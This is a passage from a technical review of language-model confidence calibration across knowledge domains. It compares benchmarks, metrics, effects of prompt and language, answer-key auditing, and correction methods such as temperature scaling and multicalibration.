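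In the first version of the study, missing data distorted the results for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had given no readable confidence for 980 of the 1,500 questions, and Cacioli's software had filled in 50 each time. This made the model's confidence look unusually variable and produced an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 answers that remained after the correction, AUROC was 0.800.

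### MIRROR's bets and mixed tasks

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests 16 models on 5,000 questions in eight domains: arithmetic, factual, linguistic, logical, procedural, social, spatial and temporal. It measures confidence in five ways, each in a separate run. The model bets 1 to 10 points on its answer, may skip the question for a guaranteed point, chooses between a hard and an easy question, may call a tool, or just answers while software counts its hedging words.

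The benchmark's main score, the MIRROR gap, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, calculated for each domain and then averaged. It doesn't measure confidence, because the formula leaves out the size of the bets. The gap was positive for all 16 models, with a mean of 0.17. Wang interprets this as universal overconfidence, but an absolute difference can't be negative. Every model got more questions right when it had to bet. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 66% right with bets and 39% without. In a check on three of the models, the answer format alone raised accuracy by 4 points on average, and adding the bet raised it by another 10.

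Wang also converts the bets into confidence between 0 and 1 and reports ECEs from 0.083 to 0.526. The betting rules make these hard to interpret. A model that bets w points wins w if it is right and loses w if it is wrong, so with a probability p of being right:

expected gain = w × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore bet all 10 points, and the conversion would then make it look 100% confident. Wang acknowledges that the rule doesn't reward honest probabilities.

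The mixed tasks give better evidence of whether the models are over- or underconfident. Wang wrote 112 tasks that each combine two domains and asked the models to rate their confidence of success from 0 to 100 before answering. Every model had a mean confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%, so every model was overconfident by at least 19 points. Since the tasks were hard, the hard-easy effect could explain much of this overconfidence.

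For each pair of domains, Wang reports how much higher the calibration error was on tasks that mixed the two than on tasks from a single domain. The difference ranged from 0.22 for procedural and social tasks to 0.73 for linguistic and social ones. With 112 tasks and 28 pairs, each pair has only four tasks, so replacing a few questions could change the ranking. The size of the differences is also doubtful, because the formula appears to compare confidence with the outcome of each individual task, which is either 0 or 1. Even a calibrated model with 70% confidence would then have an average error of 0.42.

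In a further experiment, Wang measured the models' willingness to act by giving them two-part tasks. A model's weak domains were those where its accuracy had been below its own median. The "confident failure rate" is the share of weak-domain parts that the model attempts by itself and gets wrong. It resembles the overconfidence rate, except that Wang infers confidence from the model's decision to attempt the part instead of asking it for a judgement.

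| Condition | Mean confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own results | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
| The model sees the scores and instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Telling models which domains they were weak in made no difference by itself, so a model may need more than its own calibration figures to become cautious. The large drop in the last row is less surprising, because the program takes work in weak domains away from the model, and only work the model keeps can count as a confident failure.

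### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

Wang concludes that models have some knowledge of which domains they are strong in but fail to act on it. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) ask the stricter question of whether a model's doubt about an answer reflects something specific to that model or only how hard the question is for language models in general.

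The study tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mixed academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. In the main version, before trying each question, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it could answer it correctly. The study measures discrimination, in particular whether differences in confidence between models match differences in success.

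The first analysis looked for hidden variables behind the yes-or-no judgements. It treated each judgement as a continuous signal cut at a threshold, which could differ between models. On general knowledge, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models seemed to rank the questions similarly by difficulty and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes. The pattern was less clear in law and didn't fit the mathematics and programming questions well.

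That shared sense of difficulty was only partly accurate. On general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for the models. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed. In law, it was only 0.04 even before they removed any questions.

They then compared the models in pairs. When model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better than B if their predictions are accurate. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for the harder mathematics set. Even this small effect disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The easier mathematics set was an exception, with an average of 0.072, but there the reasoning models had often solved the problem before predicting whether they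 could, which is the difficulty noted earlier with allowing reasoning during a confidence judgement.

For a final test, Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times. They compared the share of yes replies with the average judgement of all the models as predictors of whether that one model would be right:

| Questions | Model | AUROC, own judgement | AUROC, all models' judgement |
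|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics, easier | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Mathematics, harder | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

In six of the seven rows, the group predicted a model's success better than the model did. This alone doesn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge, because averaging many judgements removes noise, so the group could predict better even if the model had a little private information. The comparison of pairs is stronger evidence, although its yes-or-no judgements don't show smaller differences in confidence.

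There is also some evidence that models contain more information than their self-reports show. Kadavath and colleagues' trained P(IK) scores contained a little information about the particular model. In law, a simple classifier that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Gemini Flash's reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.788, far above the 0.474 for the model's own confidence, though the classifier had the advantage of learning from graded answers. So "no signs" describes models' self-reports better than it describes what someone could extract from the models.

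The disagreement with MIRROR is smaller than it looks. If spatial problems are hard for all language models, a model that doubts its spatial answers is right to do so, even if it knows nothing specific to itself. To demonstrate that kind of self-knowledge, MIRROR would need to show that a model's confidence predicts its own strong domains better than another model's confidence does. Wang's other figures suggest that self-knowledge is weak. Across 11 models, the correlation between accuracy in a domain and confidence on tasks that implicitly required the same skill was only 0.02 to 0.18. These are averages of absolute values, so they would be above zero even if accuracy and confidence were unrelated.

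One of Cacioli's comparisons also fits the idea of a general sense of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 discriminated better overall than Opus 4.1, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.708. Cacioli examined the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Opus 4.5's confidence was 7.9 points lower on those it still got wrong, which Cacioli calls better monitoring, but it was also 7.8 points lower on those it now got right. The newer model was apparently less confident on this group of hard questions as a whole, without being much better at distinguishing the ones it would answer correctly.

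### Differences between languages

A model can also seem confident in one language and hesitant in another because languages differ in how they express doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models had to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain" in each answer. Native speakers labelled GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those labels did the same for the Llama models' phrases.

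The study measures direction through wording. As noted earlier, its overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o this was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Multiplying by how often the model used strong wording gives the share of all questions with a confident mistake:

| Language | Strongly worded answers | Wrong among these | Confident mistakes among all answers |
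|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% | 11% | about 5% |
| Mandarin | 80% | 18% | about 14% |

GPT-4o's published overconfidence rate was 1.6 times as high in Mandarin as in English. As a share of all answers, overconfidence was three times as high, because GPT-4o also used strong wording almost twice as often in Mandarin. Lower accuracy explains little of the difference, since accuracy fell only from 81% in English to 76% in Mandarin.

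In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's answers had weak wording, although 77% were right, so at least 36% were both weakly worded and correct. Whether this makes the model underconfident in Japanese depends on how much doubt readers infer from the wording. Japanese speakers use such phrases routinely, and in a second experiment, bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent.

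The comparison has several weak points. Half of the example answers in the prompt expressed certainty and half expressed doubt, which probably affected how often the models expressed each. The annotators agreed less about Mandarin than about any other language. The researchers also collected GPT-4o's Mandarin answers about five months after the others, and the model may have changed in between.

Numerical confidence seems less sensitive to language. In Kale's experiment, translating questions into Marathi barely changed ECE. The two studies used different models and languages, but the contrast suggests that much of the difference between languages in the first study comes from phrasing. Researchers comparing languages should ask models to express confidence in percentages as well as words.

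### Measuring confidence by abstention

Letting a model decline to answer reveals something about its confidence without asking it for a number. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built on this principle for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each answer is a short fact, such as a date, a name or a section of a statute, and the models can't search for it.

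The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, which leads to three scores:

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Refusals count as zero, so a model that declined every question would score 0. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored higher than that. Most models gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though the prompt encouraged them to abstain. This is good evidence that they were overconfident on these questions, which the makers had selected to be hard.

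The hallucination rate measures a model's willingness to answer, not the reliability of its answers. A model that never declines and gives no partly right answers has a hallucination rate of 100%, whether it gets 10% or 99% of the questions right. In the original test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. From these figures, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 44% of GPT-5's and about 42% of Haiku's were right. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it answered far fewer questions.

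### What refusals conceal

The net score can be identical for models with opposite habits. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 6% |
| Net score | +10 | +10 |

Model A guesses freely and model B usually declines. B's results are compatible with very different levels of knowledge, so we can't yet call A overconfident and B underconfident. Requiring B to give its best guess on the 80 questions it declined would show how many it can answer.

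Suppose 60 of the 80 guesses are right. If we treat answering as confidence and declining as doubt, B has a conservativeness rate of 60% and an overconfidence rate of 5%. Its signed gap is −0.55, which makes it very underconfident, and it would have scored +50 by answering everything. If only 8 of the 80 guesses are right, the conservativeness rate is 8%, the signed gap is −0.03, and answering everything would have given a net score of −54. The original table would look the same in both cases.

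The guesses should come from a separate run in which the model has to answer every question. They work best with open questions like those in AA-Omniscience, where a lucky guess is unlikely. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of its forced guesses right, and the experimenter would mistake these lucky guesses for evidence that the model had refused needlessly. MIRROR's results are another reason for caution, because changing the rules of the game also changed how many questions the models got right.

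Even when we know the guesses, a refusal may be a sensible response to the stakes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points and declining earns nothing, a model gains by answering only when:

probability of being right > k / (1 + k)

For the net score, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to half a point, which would move the threshold to 33%. A calibrated model should then answer more questions, even though its confidence in each answer is unchanged. Their prompt doesn't mention points, so models may weigh wrong answers differently, and two models with the same confidence in every answer could have different refusal rates.

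### The current version and results by domain

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026 and says it has 3,000 questions, still on 42 topics. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, added new ones, and corrected others. Most models score lower on this version because of the new selection, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones.

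In early December 2026, the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

| Score | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (highest setting) | 67 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (highest setting) | 79% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

Fable's net score and accuracy imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and refusals or partly right answers to another 9%, so its hallucination rate must be around 57%. Although Fable is the best model by net score, it answers wrongly more often than it declines when it doesn't have the right answer. Still, about 87% of its clearly right or wrong answers are right. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, which shows that a model can do well on this measure by refusing often.

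The results by domain are less informative than the overall ones. The page shows them as a heat map of net scores, with green for the best model in each domain and red for the worst. The colors make it easy to compare models in law, but not to compare law with health for one model, since a model could be green in a domain where it is still often wrong.

In the 2025 results, no model led in every domain. Claude Opus 4.1 was best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in the other two domains. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. These rankings combine how much a model knows with how readily it answers, so leading in law doesn't show that a model is well calibrated there. To show that, we would need the number of right, wrong and declined answers in each domain, along with the model's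 answers when forced to guess on the questions it declined.

Individual topics also have few questions, about 71 on average (3,000 questions across 42 topics). For a model with Fable's overall results, the 95% interval around the net score on a topic of that size would be about ±16 points.

### What recurs and what depends on the method

The most consistent finding is that models differ in their general level of confidence, and that this level carries over from one category to another. In Moran and Whiting's study, a model that answered yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on the others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The recommender study found the same pattern using percentages. This stable confidence produces the hard-easy effect.

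Models are also overconfident on hard questions in MIRROR's mixed tasks, the first AA-Omniscience results and the LifeEval study. They can be overconfident in this way without having a special weakness in any subject.

Results for particular subjects are much less consistent across studies. Law belongs to the domain with the best discrimination in the Atlas, yet on Moran and Whiting's legal questions, Gemini Flash's confidence predicted correctness no better than chance. The Atlas used multiple-choice exam questions and asked for a numerical confidence rating with each answer, while Moran and Whiting used a benchmark of legal reasoning tasks and asked for a yes-or-no confidence judgment before the answer. Either difference could explain the contradiction, so neither result supports a general statement about how well models judge their legal answers.

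How a model is asked to express its confidence can matter more than the subject of the question. Twenty of the Atlas models had also taken another test, which asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Across these models, Cacioli found no correlation between how well those decisions separated right answers from wrong ones and how well the models' stated confidence percentages did so on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, which is extreme underconfidence, but its percentages on MMLU separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.769. By contrast, three Gemma 3 models passed Cacioli's validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their percentages on MMLU were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

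## Testing whether category scores hold up and using them to correct confidence

How a model is asked can affect the gap between its confidence and accuracy more than the subject does. A gap measured on law questions could therefore come from the prompt, missing judgements or mistakes in the answer key. An experimenter should check for these problems before recomputing the gap on new questions, because using the same prompt and the same kind of answer key would repeat the same errors.

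### Asking again in different words

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked five small open models for their confidence on MMLU-Pro in two ways, as a decimal between 0 and 1 and as a percentage:

| Model | Signed gap, decimal | Signed gap, percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.60 | +0.32 |
| Phi-4 mini | +0.61 | +0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.78 | +0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.71 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.67 | +0.65 |

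All five models were heavily overconfident on both scales, but Llama's gap almost halved on the new one. The change of scale may not be the only reason, because Llama's decimal figure averages three wordings of the question, while its percentage figure comes from one. The other two wordings produced too few readable percentage replies.

Rewording the question can also change accuracy, which changes the gap even if confidence stays the same. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 28% when the instruction was no longer next to the story. On MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the same change moved the models' accuracy by at most about 6 points. If two knowledge categories use different question formats, the prompt alone could therefore create a difference between their gaps.

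*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested how the wording of the verification-time question affects confidence. It kept 99 answers each from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fixed and reworded the question in two ways, once as a paraphrase and once to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. Confidence in an answer moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers.

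The signed gap can't have moved by more than the average absolute change, because increases and decreases partly cancel. A category gap of 5 points could come from wording alone, but a larger gap can remain after accounting for wording. DeepSeek's average confidence when checking answers was 77.6% and its accuracy was 90.9%, a gap of −13 points. Even if every change had been upward, the gap would still have been about −5 points. When DeepSeek gave its confidence together with the same answers, ECE was only 0.029, so that gap was at most 3 points in either direction.

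### Counting the missing judgements

Some replies contain no readable confidence, and how often this happens can depend on the prompt. Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for 0.2% of the items in SST-2, a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, when the question was worded one way. The figure was 94% to 99% with three other wordings. An average over all the wordings would have hidden the difference, so readable replies have to be counted separately for each combination of model, category and prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* leaves out any combination in which less than 80% of replies contain a readable confidence.

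Even when a model gives a readable confidence value for 80% of its answers, the missing values can make it unclear whether the model is over- or underconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 law questions and gets 75 right, but gives readable confidence values for only 80 of them, with an average of 85%. If the 20 missing values were all 0%, average confidence would be 68%, and if they were all 100%, it would be 88%. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) could therefore be anywhere from −0.07 to +0.13. These are extreme cases, but the calculation requires no assumption about why the values are missing. If the range includes zero, it's worth asking the model for the missing values again before calling it over- or underconfident.

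### Auditing the answer key

In the study of DeepSeek and Sonnet, right answers marked wrong raised the measured signed gaps. At least one of these mistakes came from the answer key, which listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, although the model's answer of eight was correct. But the researchers inspected only answers marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right. A fairer audit takes a random sample of answers marked right and answers marked wrong from every category, and hides the model's confidence from the checker.

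The grading software also needs checking. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked its five models to reason step by step, their average accuracy on ARC-Challenge seemed to fall from 80% to 14%. The software had searched for the answer's letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A better search of the same replies gave 76%. Signed gaps computed with the original software would have included about 61 points of false overconfidence.

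Repeating a measurement on a second benchmark doesn't always reveal errors in the first one's answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory (2026)* found that later benchmarks contain errors carried over unchanged from MMLU-Pro's key. A gap between confidence and accuracy that appears on both benchmarks could therefore reflect the same errors.

Wrong labels in the training data can also turn an overconfident model into an underconfident one. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need (2026)* tested this with small models that assign probabilities to a list of options. The models went from 6.6 points overconfident with clean labels to 4.6 points underconfident when 10% of the labels were randomly wrong, while ECE hardly changed (7.0% and 6.4%). The wrong labels affected both the training and the later adjustment of confidence, and there was only one run at each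 noise level, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the shift.

### Correction as a test on new questions

Once the data are clean, the experimenter can measure each category's gap on half of its questions and subtract it from the model's confidence on the other half. If the gap is real, this should reduce the Brier score. For a correction c and a gap g on the new questions, before correction:

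change in Brier score = c² − 2cg

The formula holds as long as every corrected confidence stays between 0 and 1. Its result is negative, meaning the Brier score improves, only if the new gap has the same sign as the amount subtracted and is more than half as large. Suppose the first half of the chemistry questions gave a gap of +0.10. If the gap on the second half is +0.08, subtracting 0.10 lowers the Brier score by 0.006. If the gap is +0.03, the same correction raises the score by 0.004.

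Random variation in the first half makes some corrections too large and others too small. On average, a correction helps only if the true gap is larger than the standard error of its estimate, which is about 0.05 for 100 questions at 70% accuracy.

The fair test of separate corrections for each category is to compare them with a single correction, the pooled gap, applied to every category. An improvement over uncorrected confidence doesn't show a category effect, because a model that is equally overconfident everywhere would also benefit. The separate corrections are worth keeping only if they do better than the single one on new questions.

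Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal rule that works like a series of bets. A running total starts at 1, and each new question multiplies it by a number above 1 if the correction reduced the squared error or below 1 if it increased the error. The threshold for adopting a correction is 20, because a correction that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of finishing with a total that high. The threshold rises in proportion to the number of corrections tested, so choosing among 57 would require a total of 1,140. In 47,400 replays of their data, each split differently into fitting and testing sets, this rule adopted a helpful correction 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conservative standard test.

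A lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one test on maths problems, a system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.90. A correction lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. Thresholds therefore need to be reset after any correction.

### Why one correction can't repair opposite errors

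Developers often correct confidence with a single temperature, which moves every probability towards or away from 50%. Take the earlier example in which a model gives 80% confidence to every answer but gets 95% of its history questions and 65% of its chemistry questions right:

| Correction | Gap in history | Gap in chemistry | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.160 |
| Temperature 2 (80% becomes 67%) | −0.28 | +0.02 | 0.178 |
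| Temperature 0.47 (80% becomes 95%) | 0 | +0.30 | 0.183 |
| Separate shifts of +0.15 and −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.138 |

Each temperature corrects confidence in one subject and makes it worse in the other. No function of confidence alone can correct both, because it maps 80% to the same new number in each subject. The correction must also depend on the question's category.

Yan and Guo show this happening in practice. The earlier account of their single temperature left open whether cancellation or dilution explained the result. The figures for their smallest model point to cancellation:

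| Domain | Share of questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32% | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medicine | 66% | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Law | 1.4% | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| Pooled | 100% | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| Weighted average of the four | 100% | 1.17% | 1.37% |

The temperature reduced overconfidence on general questions from 3.0 to 1.4 points, but it left the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medicine, where the gap had been zero, and by 2.0 points on finance. These opposite errors cancelled within the confidence bins, so pooled ECE fell by almost three quarters even though calibration within the domains got slightly worse on average. Yan and Guo recommend fitting a temperature for each domain when a question's domain is known.

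### Multicalibration

Correcting each category separately is simple when every question belongs to only one. But a question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law, and correcting confidence in one category can make calibration worse in the other. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. In each group, answers given 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. This is stricter than requiring a signed gap of zero in each category, because overconfidence at some levels can cancel out underconfidence at others.

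Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use a method that corrects the worst error first:

1. Collect graded answers, and sort their confidence into a fixed set of levels.
2. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, square the difference between confidence and accuracy, and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
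3. Find the combination with the largest result, and replace the confidence in its answers with their actual accuracy.
4. Recalculate all the errors, since the changed answers may also belong to other groups. Repeat until the error in every group is below a limit.
5. Apply the same replacements, in the same order, to new answers.

In the history and chemistry example, step 2 gives 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125 for each subject. Changing the confidence for history to 95% lowers the Brier score by exactly that amount, from 0.16 to 0.14875, and then changing the confidence for chemistry to 65% lowers it to 0.1375. Because every replacement lowers the Brier score on the graded answers, the procedure can't return to an earlier set of confidence values.

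The limit in step 4 is looser for small groups, so a small category can remain badly calibrated after the procedure has met its target. If the limit allows an average squared error of 0.002, or about 4 percentage points, in a group with half of the questions, it allows 0.1, or about 32 points, in a group with 1% of them.

When the groups are unknown, the procedure can search for them in a numerical representation of each item. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge (2026)* does this for models that judge which of two responses is better, and finds that supplying known groups can reduce the remaining error.

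### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to Qwen3 8B's answers on four benchmarks, using P(True) as the initial confidence score. They formed some of the calibration groups by clustering similar questions into topics. They based others on ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier step or treated several answers as plausible. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, answered these questions.

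These features revealed confidence errors that correction by topic had missed. After correction by topic alone, 87 computer security answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%. They looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But only 50% were right among the 34 answers where the reasoning included several plausible options, compared with 91% of the other 53.

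The table compares confidence corrections on new questions. The topic error is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, for the topic where this average was largest.

| Benchmark | Brier, topics | Brier, reasoning | Brier, both | Worst topic, topics | Worst topic, reasoning | Worst topic, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
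| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.192 | 0.096 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. The gain came from telling good answers from bad ones within a topic, not from better calibration of the topics themselves. The average topic error was 0.008 to 0.015 with topics alone and 0.010 to 0.014 with both. The worst-topic error rose on two benchmarks and fell on the other two, but chance could explain all of these changes, since the largest, 0.020 on TriviaQA, is about as large as the standard error of each figure.

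Compared with a single correction for all answers, the reasoning groups also lowered both the average and the worst topic error on every benchmark, even though they used no information about topics. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on how the model reasoned rather than on what the question was about. This explanation fits MMLU better than PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works. On PopQA, the average topic error was 0.041 with the single correction, 0.032 with the reasoning groups and 0.009 with the topic groups, so the topic still mattered.

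### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can train a model to predict whether it will be right, instead of correcting its confidence afterwards. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), using ten open models on MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA and simple arithmetic. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and the researchers trained each model to predict the probability it gave to the right option. They kept whole categories out of training, which for MMLU-Pro were computer science, history and philosophy.

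Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out categories. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the rise may come from a change in format, since confidence after training came from an added output rather than from text.

Much of what the models had learned was something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option:

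consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

If a model is certain of a wrong option, its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0. On the held-out categories of MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on MedMCQA, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was greatly overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option.

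Arithmetic gave the opposite result. After training on a set that included easy addition and harder multiplication, the models' confidence on held-out easy multiplication followed accuracy more closely. But when Yax and colleagues tested these models on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence again followed consistency. Across all the data, the further a question was from the training questions, the more confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

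The order of learning fits this account. Early in training, the models learned to match their confidence to the consistency of their answers. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, they later learned to predict accuracy on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to the held-out categories. The models' ability to recognize when they were undecided therefore transferred between subjects, but their knowledge of where they were confidently wrong did not. Training a model's confidence on medicine should reduce confident mistakes there, but there is little reason to expect the same in law. The experiments used fairly small models and no reasoning, so larger models might transfer more.

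### After a change of model, prompt or question mix

A correction is specific to the model and prompt that produced the data. Yan and Guo's three models came from the same family and learned from the same decisions, yet each needed a different temperature. Adding 13 points to DeepSeek's checking judgements on the trivia questions would remove their average underconfidence. The same addition to the confidence it gave with its answers would probably make it overconfident, because that confidence was already close to its accuracy.

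A change in the mix of questions is easier to handle if the questions within each category stay similar. The correction for each category stays the same, and the pooled gap becomes the average of the category gaps, weighted by their new shares. For example, if the gaps are −0.10 in history and +0.10 in chemistry, the expected pooled gap for a service whose questions are 80% chemistry and 20% history is +0.06.

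If the questions within the categories change too, an old correction can do harm. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling (2026)* notes that a temperature fitted to one dataset works poorly on others. Fedorova and colleagues tested how well multicalibration transfers by fitting topic corrections on PopQA, where Qwen3 8B got 21% of the questions right, and applying them to MMLU, where it got 83% right. The corrections worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.432. Adding the reasoning groups reduced it to 0.269, which was still worse than no correction. The corrections transferred well between more similar benchmarks. Topic corrections fitted on MMLU lowered the Brier score on MMLU-Pro from 0.359 to 0.171, close to the 0.163 from fitting them on MMLU-Pro itself.

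A correction that reduces error on average can still increase it in one category. When Dey and colleagues adapted a correction for a Llama model to harder maths problems, the average squared error fell by 0.006, but in prealgebra it rose by 0.005.

An experimenter can catch such failures by holding back some graded questions from each category. After the model or prompt changes, the experimenter has the model answer them again and compares its uncorrected gap with the stored correction. If users now ask different questions, the held-back set needs new ones too. By the formula above, applying the correction makes the model's confidence worse once the gap has changed sign or shrunk to less than half of the correction.
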